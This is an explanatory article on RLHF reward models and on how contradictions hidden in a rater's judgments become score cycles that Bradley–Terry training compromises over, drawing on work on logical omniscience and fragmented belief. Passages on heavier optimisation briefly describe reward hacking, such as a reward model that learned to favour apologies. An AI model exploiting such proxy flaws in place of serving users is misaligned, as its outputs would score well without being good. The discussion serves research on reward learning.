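# Preference learning when human raters do not see what their judgments imply

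## Reward models and contradictions that raters do not notice

Preference learning is a way of training AI systems on human judgments about which of their outputs are better. Developers use it when nobody can write a test for a good answer, such as when tact or tone matters. People called raters compare outputs, and a reward model, usually a neural network, learns from their comparisons to score any output. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

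The procedure relies on a rater's judgments being consistent enough for one score to represent them. Sometimes a rater makes several judgments that are individually sensible and sincere but that no AI system could satisfy together. The rater may never notice, because the conflict appears only when someone works out what the judgments jointly imply. The developers still need a score, and whatever they do about the conflict, including nothing, affects how the system will behave in the cases where it arises.

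### How comparisons become a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip with the better behaviour. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which a reward formula is hard to write by hand. With language models, raters compare two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips, but the mathematics is the same.

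That mathematics goes back to a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Every output has a score r, and the probability that the rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A leads by 1 and to about 90% when A leads by 2.2. Conversely, if a rater chooses A over B in nine cases out of ten, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

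Developers train the reward model on many comparisons, adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. To do this, they minimise the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the recorded comparisons. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this amounts to logistic regression on score differences, and developers can use it without believing that human values are literally a single number.

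Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that the single number has to summarise. Lambert adds that the economic theory behind such scores guarantees a single utility number only for preferences that meet certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF.

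Developers can use the finished score to pick the best of several replies that the AI system has written, or they can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the standard goal, which *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) sets out, is to maximise

average score − τ × KL(trained system, starting system)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained system's replies have drifted from those it gave before this training. The number τ sets how heavily drift is penalized. When τ is small, the score strongly influences what the system does.

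### A rater with three reasonable rules

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A user asks an assistant directly whether a colleague has epilepsy. The colleague does have it, and the assistant knows this because the colleague mentioned it in confidence. The rater accepts three general rules for the assistant:

- J1: never state a falsehood.
- J2: never disclose a confidence.
- J3: answer every direct question.

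Three replies are possible, and each of them breaks one rule.

| Reply | Content | Rules it keeps | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | The colleague has epilepsy | J1 and J3 | J2 |
| DENY | The colleague does not have epilepsy | J2 and J3 | J1 |
| DECLINE | A refusal to discuss the matter | J1 and J2 | J3 |

So the assistant can keep any two of the rules, but in this case not all three. (The example assumes that the refusal itself gives nothing away; otherwise DECLINE would not protect the secret.) Real developers face similar trade-offs. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude includes advice on difficult cases, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information.

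Now suppose the rater compares replies two at a time, over ten similar cases for each pair, and never sees all three together.

| Pair | Rater's choices | What the pair makes salient |
|---|---|---|
| TELL or DENY | TELL in 9 of 10 | Honesty |
| DECLINE or TELL | DECLINE in 8 of 10 | Secrecy |
| DENY or DECLINE | DENY in 7 of 10 | Answering the question |

Each row makes sense on its own. Raters can prefer TELL to DENY because it is true, DENY to DECLINE because it at least gives the user an answer, and DECLINE to TELL because it keeps a confidence. But together these majority preferences form a cycle. To agree with all three, a reward model would have to score TELL higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows more generally that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Training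 on a cycle still produces three scores, which are a compromise among the thirty choices.

The rater's stated judgments are the rules and comparisons the rater gave before anyone pointed out their consequences. A **hidden contradiction** is a set of stated judgments that cannot all be satisfied, when the rater has not made the inference that shows this. In the example the inference is short. The true answer to the question is yes, which J2 forbids, and the false answer is no, which J1 forbids. J3 forbids giving neither. A rater can hold all three rules for years without making this inference, partly because most direct questions do not involve anyone's secrets and partly because of how people reason. If the rater makes the inference and still insists on all three rules, the contradiction remains but is no longer hidden.

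A **minimal inconsistent set** is a set of judgments that cannot all hold together, but become consistent if any one is removed. J1, J2 and J3 form such a set in the colleague case. If the rater also thinks that replies should be polite, the four judgments are still inconsistent, but the set is not minimal, because removing the politeness judgment would leave the other three inconsistent. Finding a minimal inconsistent set narrows down which judgments to reconsider, since the rater has to give up at least one of its members, and giving up any one resolves the inconsistency among them.

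Like the rules, the three majority comparisons form a minimal inconsistent set. If we drop the preference for DENY over DECLINE, which came from the wish to have questions answered, the other two majorities rank DECLINE first, TELL second and DENY last. Dropping J3 itself also leads to DECLINE. Giving up secrecy leads to TELL and giving up honesty leads to DENY, whether we drop the comparison or the rule. Logic does not favour any of these three repairs.

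### Slips, missing opinions, wording and disagreement

Inconsistency in rating data is common, but researchers have mostly measured kinds other than the one this section discusses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly the same thing. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

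Some of these cases are random slips. One rater gave the same faulty reply, in which the AI had merely repeated the prompt, 47 points once and 1 point another time, and the 47 probably came from careless reading. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Independent slips average out as data accumulates. In the invented example, some of the six minority choices may well be slips. The comparisons alone do not rule out that slips also produced the cycle, since ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about one time in six, and the majority for DENY over DECLINE is no larger than that. But the rules show that the cycle is not a slip, because J1, J2 and J3 clash in this case however carefully the rater reads.

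The rater with the three rules holds conflicting opinions, but other ratings reflect no opinion. One PRISM rater scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a stock greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such an exchange contains hardly anything to have a preference about, so the scores carry no information about what the rater values.

Wording effects are harder to distinguish from hidden contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed little except in technical phrasing. The invented rater's choices also depend on what each question brings to mind. But a wording effect produces two verdicts on the same content, so a better question can remove the conflict. TELL, DENY and DECLINE are different acts, and rephrasing the question cannot make the three rules compatible.

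Finally, raters can disagree with one another even when each of them is consistent. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One reply ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and the raters differed over which was better. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of the comparisons in their two datasets, and traced most of them to taste or unclear prompts rather than to mistakes. Standard reward models gave these pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which the raters agreed. A hidden contradiction, by contrast, lies within one person's judgments, so it can arise even when there is only one rater.

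Asking the same question again, the usual check for unreliable raters, does not detect hidden contradictions. If the invented rater made the majority choice ten times out of ten in every pair, the rater would pass any test of stability over time, and could also pass tests with new wording or a different order. The answers would look like genuine preferences on the criteria proposed by Ghafouri and colleagues. Their figures of 20% and 36% therefore do not estimate how common hidden contradictions are.

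### Four treatments and the effect of optimisation

Developers who have such judgments in their data can treat them in four ways:

- They can train on the stated judgments without correcting them for consistency, a policy of deference.
- They can assume that some of the judgments are errors, and infer what the rater prefers through a model of how the rater goes wrong.
- They can replace the judgments with their reflective closure, that is, the judgments the rater would still endorse after seeing what they imply and revising until no conflict remains.
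- They can show the rater the unnoticed consequence and let the rater respond, which is called exposure, for instance by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in a debate.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) draws a related contrast between asking people whether they prefer A or B and asking them the same question "in light of argument S". It suggests that the direct question may give less accurate answers.

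In practice, software often makes the choice. The data pipeline of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trains reward models, looks for cycles in the labels. If a cycle contradicts a reference model that the developers consider aligned with human judgment, the pipeline corrects the conflicting labels or gives them less weight. A filter like this, applied to the invented rater's labels, would in effect override one of the three rules without letting the rater choose which.

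The choice matters more because optimisation can change the rater's mixture of answers. In the exact solution to the training goal given above, the system gives each reply its original probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two replies were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.5, the rater prefers the higher-scoring one 62% of the time. With τ = 1, the trained system also gives that reply 62% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the system gives it more than 99% of the time. So if the treatment of a contradiction gives one reply a slightly higher score, the trained system can end up giving that reply almost every time.

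Heavier optimisation also causes a problem, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want. The trained system starts to produce replies that were rare or absent in the comparison data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, and these can score well without being good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline in quality, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less.

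More data does help against ordinary errors in the score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) start from earlier measurements by Gao and colleagues, in which true quality first rose with the square root of K, the divergence from the starting system, and then stalled or fell. They add the number of comparisons, M, and find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit imposed by the amount of data by about 41%. In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human raters, this formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

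The mathematical model behind this law assumes that every reply has a true score and that the comparisons, however noisy, depend on these scores. The invented rater picks TELL over DENY nine times in ten, DECLINE over TELL eight times in ten and DENY over DECLINE seven times in ten. No three scores could produce all three majorities. With a thousand more comparisons per pair, the developers could estimate these rates more precisely, but they still would not know which of the three replies the assistant should give.

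## How people come to miss the consequences of what they accept

A rater who accepts J1, J2 and J3 can infer, without further information, that they conflict over the colleague's epilepsy. People often fail to make such inferences, but the usual theories of knowledge and choice don't allow for this because they assume logical omniscience, which means that a person who knows some things also knows everything that follows from them.

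### Why standard theories assume logical omniscience

Economists and philosophers usually represent a person's knowledge by the set of states of the world that the person considers possible. Each state is a complete and consistent description of how things might be, and the person knows a statement if it is true in all of them. If someone knows the axioms of set theory, the axioms hold in all of that person's states. Since the states are consistent, the theorems hold there too, so the person counts as knowing every theorem, even those that nobody has proved yet. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, uses this example to trace to the consistency of the states the assumption that people know everything their knowledge implies.

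Suppose the invented rater is sure that some assistant always keeps all three rules. In every consistent state where it does, nobody ever asks it directly about a secret it knows. On the standard picture, the rater is therefore certain that nobody will ask, when in fact the rater has not thought about whether anyone will.

Assuming logical omniscience also leads to bad advice. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. The answer is on a note within easy reach, and Watson should obviously look at it. But a logically omniscient Watson would already be certain of the answer, so under standard decision theory even the tiny effort of looking is a waste. By the same reasoning, a rater could never gain anything from seeing what a set of judgments implies.

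The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had championed this way of modelling knowledge since 1962. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1989) grants that real people are not logically omniscient, and he accounts for this by letting some of the states be inconsistent. He called these states "impossible possible worlds" because they are logically impossible but the person has not ruled them out. In one such world, a user asks about the colleague's epilepsy and the assistant follows all three rules.

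The difficulty is to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If anything goes in them, as Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, points out, the modelled person cannot make even the most elementary deductions. Elga and Rayo show why a compromise is hard to find. Suppose we require only that people respect obvious steps, so that if A obviously implies B, their confidence q in B is at least as high as their confidence in A. For a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ, this gives

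q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). Many long proofs are chains of just this kind. Anyone who respects every obvious step at once must therefore also respect conclusions that are far from obvious.

### Reading a person's possibilities off their choices

Lipman solves this by letting the person's own choices determine which impossible states to add. In his example, someone can take either $100 or a box. They read on a blackboard that the box contains f(1) dollars, where f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1, so the box holds $200. A logically omniscient person would deduce this from the blackboard and take the box.

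An ordinary person might think that all ten digits are equally likely, so the box offers a 90% chance of $200 and a 10% chance of nothing. The box is then worth $180 on average, but a cautious person may still prefer the certain $100. That choice shows that the person considers f(1) = 0 possible, so their state space must include a state in which f(1) = 0, even though arithmetic rules it out.

Lipman objects to putting every impossible state into the theory from the start, because the theory would then have to specify what people prefer after learning something impossible. For instance, they might learn that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*. The invented rater's three majorities form the same kind of cycle. Leonard Savage, who founded the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, suspected in 1967 that removing logical omniscience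 from it would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

Lipman therefore starts with the states that really are possible, and with the person's preferences after receiving each consistent set of information. If two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same preferences, the person has recognised the equivalence. If they lead to different preferences, Lipman adds impossible states in which one is true and the other is not. He also ranks information by how much it conveys to the person: I conveys at least as much as I′ if adding I′ to I changes none of the person's preferences. A state space that fits the person exists if and only if this ranking meets two conditions:

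- It is transitive.
- I conveys a set of statements exactly when it conveys each statement in the set.

Lipman acknowledges that both conditions exclude some realistic people. Someone short of time might get from I to I′, and from I′ to I″ when starting there, but never from I to I″, which violates transitivity. Someone else might infer both φ and ψ from I without considering the two together. This second person resembles the invented rater, who accepts each of the three rules without considering them together.

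### Perceived implication

*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026) defines perceived implication using only sentences and a person's preferences among bets, without a list of the states that are really possible. Each bet pays a fixed amount if at least one sentence on a list of winning conditions turns out to be true. A person perceives that φ implies ψ if, for every list that contains ψ, adding φ makes the bet no more attractive. This is because if φ is never true without ψ, a bet that includes ψ already wins whenever φ is true. The definition does not require the perceived implication to be valid.

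Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if the person's preferences are transitive (and each bet is as good as itself), it is possible to construct a set of states that matches them. Each statement is true in some of these states, and the person perceives that φ implies ψ exactly when ψ is true in every state where φ is true. More than one set of states may fit, but there is always a largest one, which contains every way things could turn out that is consistent with the person's bets.

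Their main example comes from a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and ranked three statements by likelihood:

- F: she is a feminist activist.
- T: she works as a bank teller.
- T∧F: she works as a bank teller and is a feminist activist.

Eighty-five percent of participants ranked F as more likely than T∧F, and T∧F as more likely than T. But T∧F cannot be more likely than T, because it is true only when T is true. People who rank the statements this way should be willing to pay extra for a bet on T that also wins if T∧F is true. Paying extra would show that they do not see that T∧F implies T.

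People who judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely than "bank teller" may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, much as "these are my friends Ani and John, John is from Australia" suggests that Ani is not. Or they may take "and" to mean "either", as in "he invited friends and colleagues", where each guest need only be one or the other. Offering people bets can help show whether they are using one of these readings or standard logic.

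| Reading | States where T is true | States where T∧F is true | States where F is true | Does adding T∧F improve a bet on T? | Does adding T improve a bet on T∧F? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank teller" excludes feminists | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Yes | Yes |
| "And" means "either" | w₁ | w₁, w₂ | w₂ | Yes | No |
| Standard logic | w₁, w₂ | w₂ | w₂, w₃ | No | Yes |

Someone who misses an implication can find an inferior option attractive. Let T be "Linda is a bank teller" and F be "Linda is a feminist". Option f pays 4 if T is true and 2 if T is false. Option g pays 3 if T or T∧F is true and 1 if T is false. Option f pays more whether or not Linda is a bank teller. But someone who thinks "bank teller" excludes feminists believes there is a possible state, w₂, in which T∧F is true and T is false. In w₂, f pays 2 and g seems to pay both 3 and 1, so this person cannot rule out that g is better.

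Suppose that this person realises that T∧F implies both T and F. T becomes true in w₂ as well as w₁, and F in w₂ as well as w₃, which is the standard reading. The person has not eliminated any state or learned anything about Linda. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call this implication-based updating. They contrast it with event-based updating, in which the person learns a fact and eliminates the states it excludes. In both kinds of updating, people keep the implications they already perceived. Learning a fact also preserves whatever grasp they had of "and", "or" and "not", but realising an implication may not, so correcting one inference can disrupt others.

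The betting test can also show whether a rater has missed the inference in the colleague case. The experimenter offers the rater a bet that pays if the assistant's reply leaves the question unanswered, then offers to make it also pay if the reply contains no falsehood and keeps the secret. Any reply that meets the added condition leaves the question unanswered, so the addition is worth nothing. A rater who would pay for it still imagines that a reply could satisfy all three rules.

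If the rater then works out that there is no such reply, their choices may change even if they learn nothing new about the colleague. Their choices may also change if they learn that the colleague has since told the whole office, because TELL then no longer discloses a confidence. The rater's comparisons would look the same in both cases, but the news affects only choices about this colleague, while the inference affects choices about every direct question about a secret.

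Facts and realisations can be hard to separate in experiments. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin discuss a voting experiment that Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa published in 2014. The correct colour is red or blue with equal probability, and the participant sees a signal that is right two times in three. The participant votes alongside two computers that know the colour. If it is red, both computers vote red; if it is blue, they vote blue with probability two thirds and red with probability one third. The participant wins $20 if the majority votes correctly.

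The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the colour is blue. So voting blue is at least as good as voting red, whatever the signal. Yet 80% of participants did not follow this strategy even after 40 rounds. Participants did better when they saw the computers' votes first. Participants can infer from a split vote that the colour is blue, but Piermont and Zuazo-Garin think that seeing it also makes people realise that their own vote is decisive. They propose to test this with bets placed before and after participants see the votes.

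### Inferences that stop too soon

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, trace such errors to how far people carry an inference. They represent a situation as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In belief propagation, a standard procedure for these networks, a reasoner updates one variable at a time and passes the result along the links. Their limited reasoner follows only some of the links. In their main examples, information travels at most two links from what the person has observed or chosen, and the person infers nothing from variables that are still hypothetical.

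Ellis and Spiegler illustrate this with Kakuro, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with numbers that add up to given sums. Suppose that cells *a* and *b* add up to 10, and cells *a* and *c* add up to 12. The hint *a* = 4 gives *b* = 6 and *c* = 8, each by a single subtraction. The hint *b* = 6 is just as informative for an ideal reasoner, but the player has to infer *a* before working out *c*. The limited reasoner works out *a* but misses *c*. Ellis and Spiegler offer this as a template for future experiments.

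Their account does fit existing experiments on auctions. Suppose two bidders each have private information about an object that is worth the same to both. Winning with a low bid is bad news, because it means the other bidder also bid low and probably had discouraging information. Bidders who do not consider what winning would imply tend to pay too much, which is known as the winner's curse. In an ascending auction they can watch the other bidder's behaviour instead of imagining it, and in experiments they bid more sensibly.

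The earlier models concern implications that hold with certainty. Ellis and Spiegler's mechanism also covers mistakes about probabilities. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, but many people see no reason to switch. In *Hypothetical Expected Utility*, Piermont (2021) explains this by saying that contestants treat "the host opens door 2" as if it meant only "the prize is not behind door 2". Ellis and Spiegler suggest instead that contestants overlook their own first pick when they interpret the host's choice. Both accounts predict that contestants are indifferent to switching, so behaviour alone may not show which model is right.

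The invented rater may miss the contradiction because DECLINE is not on the screen. The rater can see that TELL discloses the secret and DENY is false. To find the contradiction, the rater also has to think of DECLINE and check it against J3. If Ellis and Spiegler are right, showing all three replies together should make the contradiction easier to notice. But they also prove that longer chains of inference, or more information, do not always make a person's beliefs more accurate.

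### Why care is not enough

A conscientious rater could try to check the rules for consistency. This is easy in the colleague case, because the only things that matter are whether the reply states that the colleague has epilepsy and whether it states that the colleague doesn't have it. Each of the four possible combinations breaks at least one rule.

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so thirty facts give more than a billion. Clever methods avoid checking most of them in many practical cases, but the general problem, called satisfiability, is hard. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many problems in scheduling and packing.

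Short contradictions are much easier to verify than to find. Once J1, J2 and J3 are side by side, a few sentences can show that they clash. But a rater with a hundred rules has 161,700 sets of three to consider. At a minute each, that would take more than 330 eight-hour days, and the rater would still have to think of a situation in which each set might conflict. Some contradictions have no short demonstration even once found, at least by standard methods. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with resolution, a common technique in automated reasoning, even the shortest proofs of certain contradictions grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

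Elga and Rayo give the example of the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the system he had invented but did not see that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Russell pointed out one instance of Frege's axiom in which the inconsistency was obvious.

### Beliefs in fragments

Human memory adds a practical limit. Elga and Rayo cite the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's argument that people need a small short-term store that they can search and check for consistency quickly, but not exhaustively. The knowledge people can use therefore depends on what the situation brings to mind. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes a friend who was watching a film when the power failed, and who went upstairs to check email on a computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity too, but did not use this knowledge when deciding what to do.

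The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, describes a contradiction among his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. Lewis explained that he never believed all three in a single thought because his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel, so each fragment was consistent.

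Elga and Rayo turn this idea, which Robert Stalnaker also developed, into a theory of choice. They describe a person by an access table. Each row pairs a condition, such as what the person is attending to, with a coherent set of probabilities. The person chooses whatever is best according to the row that applies. Obvious implications are available in rows where the relevant sentences are in view, but no single row needs to contain them all, so a person can respect each obvious step without being logically omniscient. Thinking means attending to one thing after another and carrying each result over to the other rows. For example, Watson might at first be tempted to pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a very complicated sentence is true. He then works through the sentence's parts, discovers that it is a contradiction, and declines the bet.

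Elga and Rayo add that a person's values could be fragmented in the same way. This fits the invented rater well, since each pair of replies brings a different value to mind. Statistical models of rater error usually add mistakes to one underlying set of values, but a fragmented rater may have no such set to recover.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds both impossible worlds and fragments too crude. Suppose a chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. It is hard to say what impossible situation the player had in mind, such as one in which the opponent's bishop could not move. Schwarz thinks fragmentation comes closer, because the player knew every relevant fact but failed to combine them. But people can often combine two or three facts when they cannot combine seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. A limit on the number of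 inference steps, as in Ellis and Spiegler's model, seems better suited to such long calculations. The invented rater has only three short rules to combine, so that case looks more like fragmentation.

When Lewis put his fragments together, he immediately concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. He kept the belief that they were parallel and gave up the other two. A map could confirm that this revision was correct. A rater who puts the fragments together can see that at least one of J1, J2 and J3 is mistaken, but has no map to show which.

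### Whether inconsistent judgments are irrational

The preface paradox, which Makinson (1965) introduced, is the best-known argument that a person can have inconsistent beliefs without being irrational. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each of them. But the author also knows that equally careful books have contained errors, and so admits in the preface that this one surely does too. The statements and the admission cannot all be true, yet each belief seems reasonable. If the argument is right, inconsistency alone does not show that a rater is irrational, so developers cannot use it on that basis to justify correcting the rater's judgments.

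If a book contains 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be 99% confident of each statement and about 95% confident that at least one is false. Makinson held that calling the whole set of the author's beliefs rational is a stronger claim than calling each belief rational. Makinson's later paper, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

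Jacquette, in *Logic of the preface paradox*, defends consistency as a requirement of rationality. On this view, the author is confident in the statements because of the effort to remove errors, and admits that errors remain because earlier work turned out to contain them. The two claims no longer contradict each other if the author attaches each to its source. The rater could similarly say that DENY is wrong as far as honesty goes and TELL is wrong as far as secrecy goes. Those judgments are compatible, but they do not determine which reply the assistant should give.

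Elga and Rayo's theory takes a middle position, in which consistency is a goal to work towards. Rational people must grasp obvious implications when the relevant sentences are in view, and must often think further to make their fragments fit together better, but they need not have found every contradiction already. By this standard, the rater was not irrational to accept the three rules, but has a reason to reconsider them once the conflict is obvious.

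The preface paradox also does less to excuse a contradiction among a few statements than one among many. If several statements cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. For the 300 statements and the preface, that requires an average doubt of only about a third of one percent, but for three statements it requires an average doubt of a third. J1, J2 and J3 are rules rather than factual claims, so the arithmetic does not strictly apply to them, but a rater can hardly treat a clash among three rules as a remote possibility of error somewhere in a long list. And while the author can publish the book with its unknown mistake, an assistant asked the question about the colleague has to respond somehow, and every response breaks a rule.

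## What a reward model learns from contradictory judgments, and how the contradictions are found

The invented rater's thirty choices form a cycle, but a reward model trained on them still has to give TELL, DENY and DECLINE one score each. We can calculate these scores by hand because there are only three replies.

### Fitting scores to the cycle

Each reply took part in twenty comparisons, ten against each of the other two.

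| Reply | Wins against TELL | Wins against DENY | Wins against DECLINE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | – | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| DENY | 1 | – | 7 | 8 |
| DECLINE | 8 | 3 | – | 11 |

Training looks for the scores that make these choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best scores, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, which means the model predicts as many wins for each reply as there are in the data. TELL and DECLINE both won 11, so they get the same score. DENY won 8 of 20 against these two equally scored replies, so the model must give it a 40% chance against either. The other two replies therefore score higher than DENY by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

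| Preference | Rater's rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TELL over DENY | 90% | 60% |
| DECLINE over TELL | 80% | 50% |
| DENY over DECLINE | 70% | 40% |

The model weakens the rater's first preference, erases the second and reverses the third. Its error is 30 percentage points for every pair because it has to match each reply's total wins, so if it underestimates a reply's wins in one comparison, it must overestimate them by the same amount in the other. Compared with coin tossing, the scores achieve only about 6% of the improvement in log-likelihood on the thirty choices that a separate probability for each pair would bring.

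Suppose the three replies start out equally likely and the developers train the assistant on these scores with τ = 0.1. The probability of DENY falls below 1%, while TELL and DECLINE each end up just under 50%. The assistant would then disclose the colleague's epilepsy about half the time, although the rater chose DECLINE over TELL eight times in ten.

Changing one judgment would also be enough to break the tie. If the rater had chosen TELL over DECLINE three times instead of twice, TELL would have 12 wins and DECLINE 10, and the assistant would disclose the condition about 93% of the time. If the rater had chosen TELL only once, the assistant would decline about 93% of the time.

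### Why no scores reproduce a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the log odds of the choice between them. If we go around the cycle and add up the differences, they cancel:

[r(TELL) − r(DENY)] + [r(DENY) − r(DECLINE)] + [r(DECLINE) − r(TELL)] = 0

The rater's log odds are ln 9, ln(7/3) and ln 4, which add up to ln 84, or about 4.43, a total that no scores can produce. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the same argument for three replies in a cycle, each chosen over the next in two-thirds of comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general rule that Bradley–Terry scores can match a set of choice rates exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

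*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that cycles rule out a reward model, whatever formula connects scores to choice rates. The proof requires only that the reply a majority prefers should have the higher score. When there are no cycles and no ties, we can always construct suitable scores. Some reply must be unbeaten, so we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat the step with the rest.

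The cycles in that work come from pooling the rankings of people who are each consistent. If a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. In a simulation, about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings of three replies produced a cycle. With at least three raters whose rankings vary at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. The proof covers the case where all rankings are equally likely and a more general case where some replies are more popular than others.

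The paper excludes individuals with cyclic preferences, on the grounds that no system could be aligned with even one such person. The invented rater has such preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) offers a better-fitting explanation, that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. If J1, J2 and J3 counted equally on every pair, all three pairs would be tied, with one rule favouring each reply and the third favouring neither. The cycle appears because one rule dominates each comparison.

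The choice rates can help to distinguish the two explanations. Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so in a pool of such people the three rates can add up to at most 200%. The example with three equal groups reaches exactly that limit. The invented rater's rates add up to 240%, which no mixture of consistent people could produce in the long run. (With ten comparisons per pair, some of the excess could still be chance.)

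### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave the first general account of what the fitted scores represent in such cases. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing error or the criterion the rater applied. For the invented rater, the hidden context is the value that each pair brings to mind.

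If raters compare all pairs equally often and the data is unlimited, the learned scores provably rank outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being chosen over the alternatives. TELL and DECLINE each have an average win rate of 55% and DENY has 40%, so the Borda count gives the same ranking as the calculation above. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity, which predates RLHF, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently.

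A Borda count measures how often a reply wins, regardless of how strong the raters' reasons are. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students. Most of them would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they depend on.

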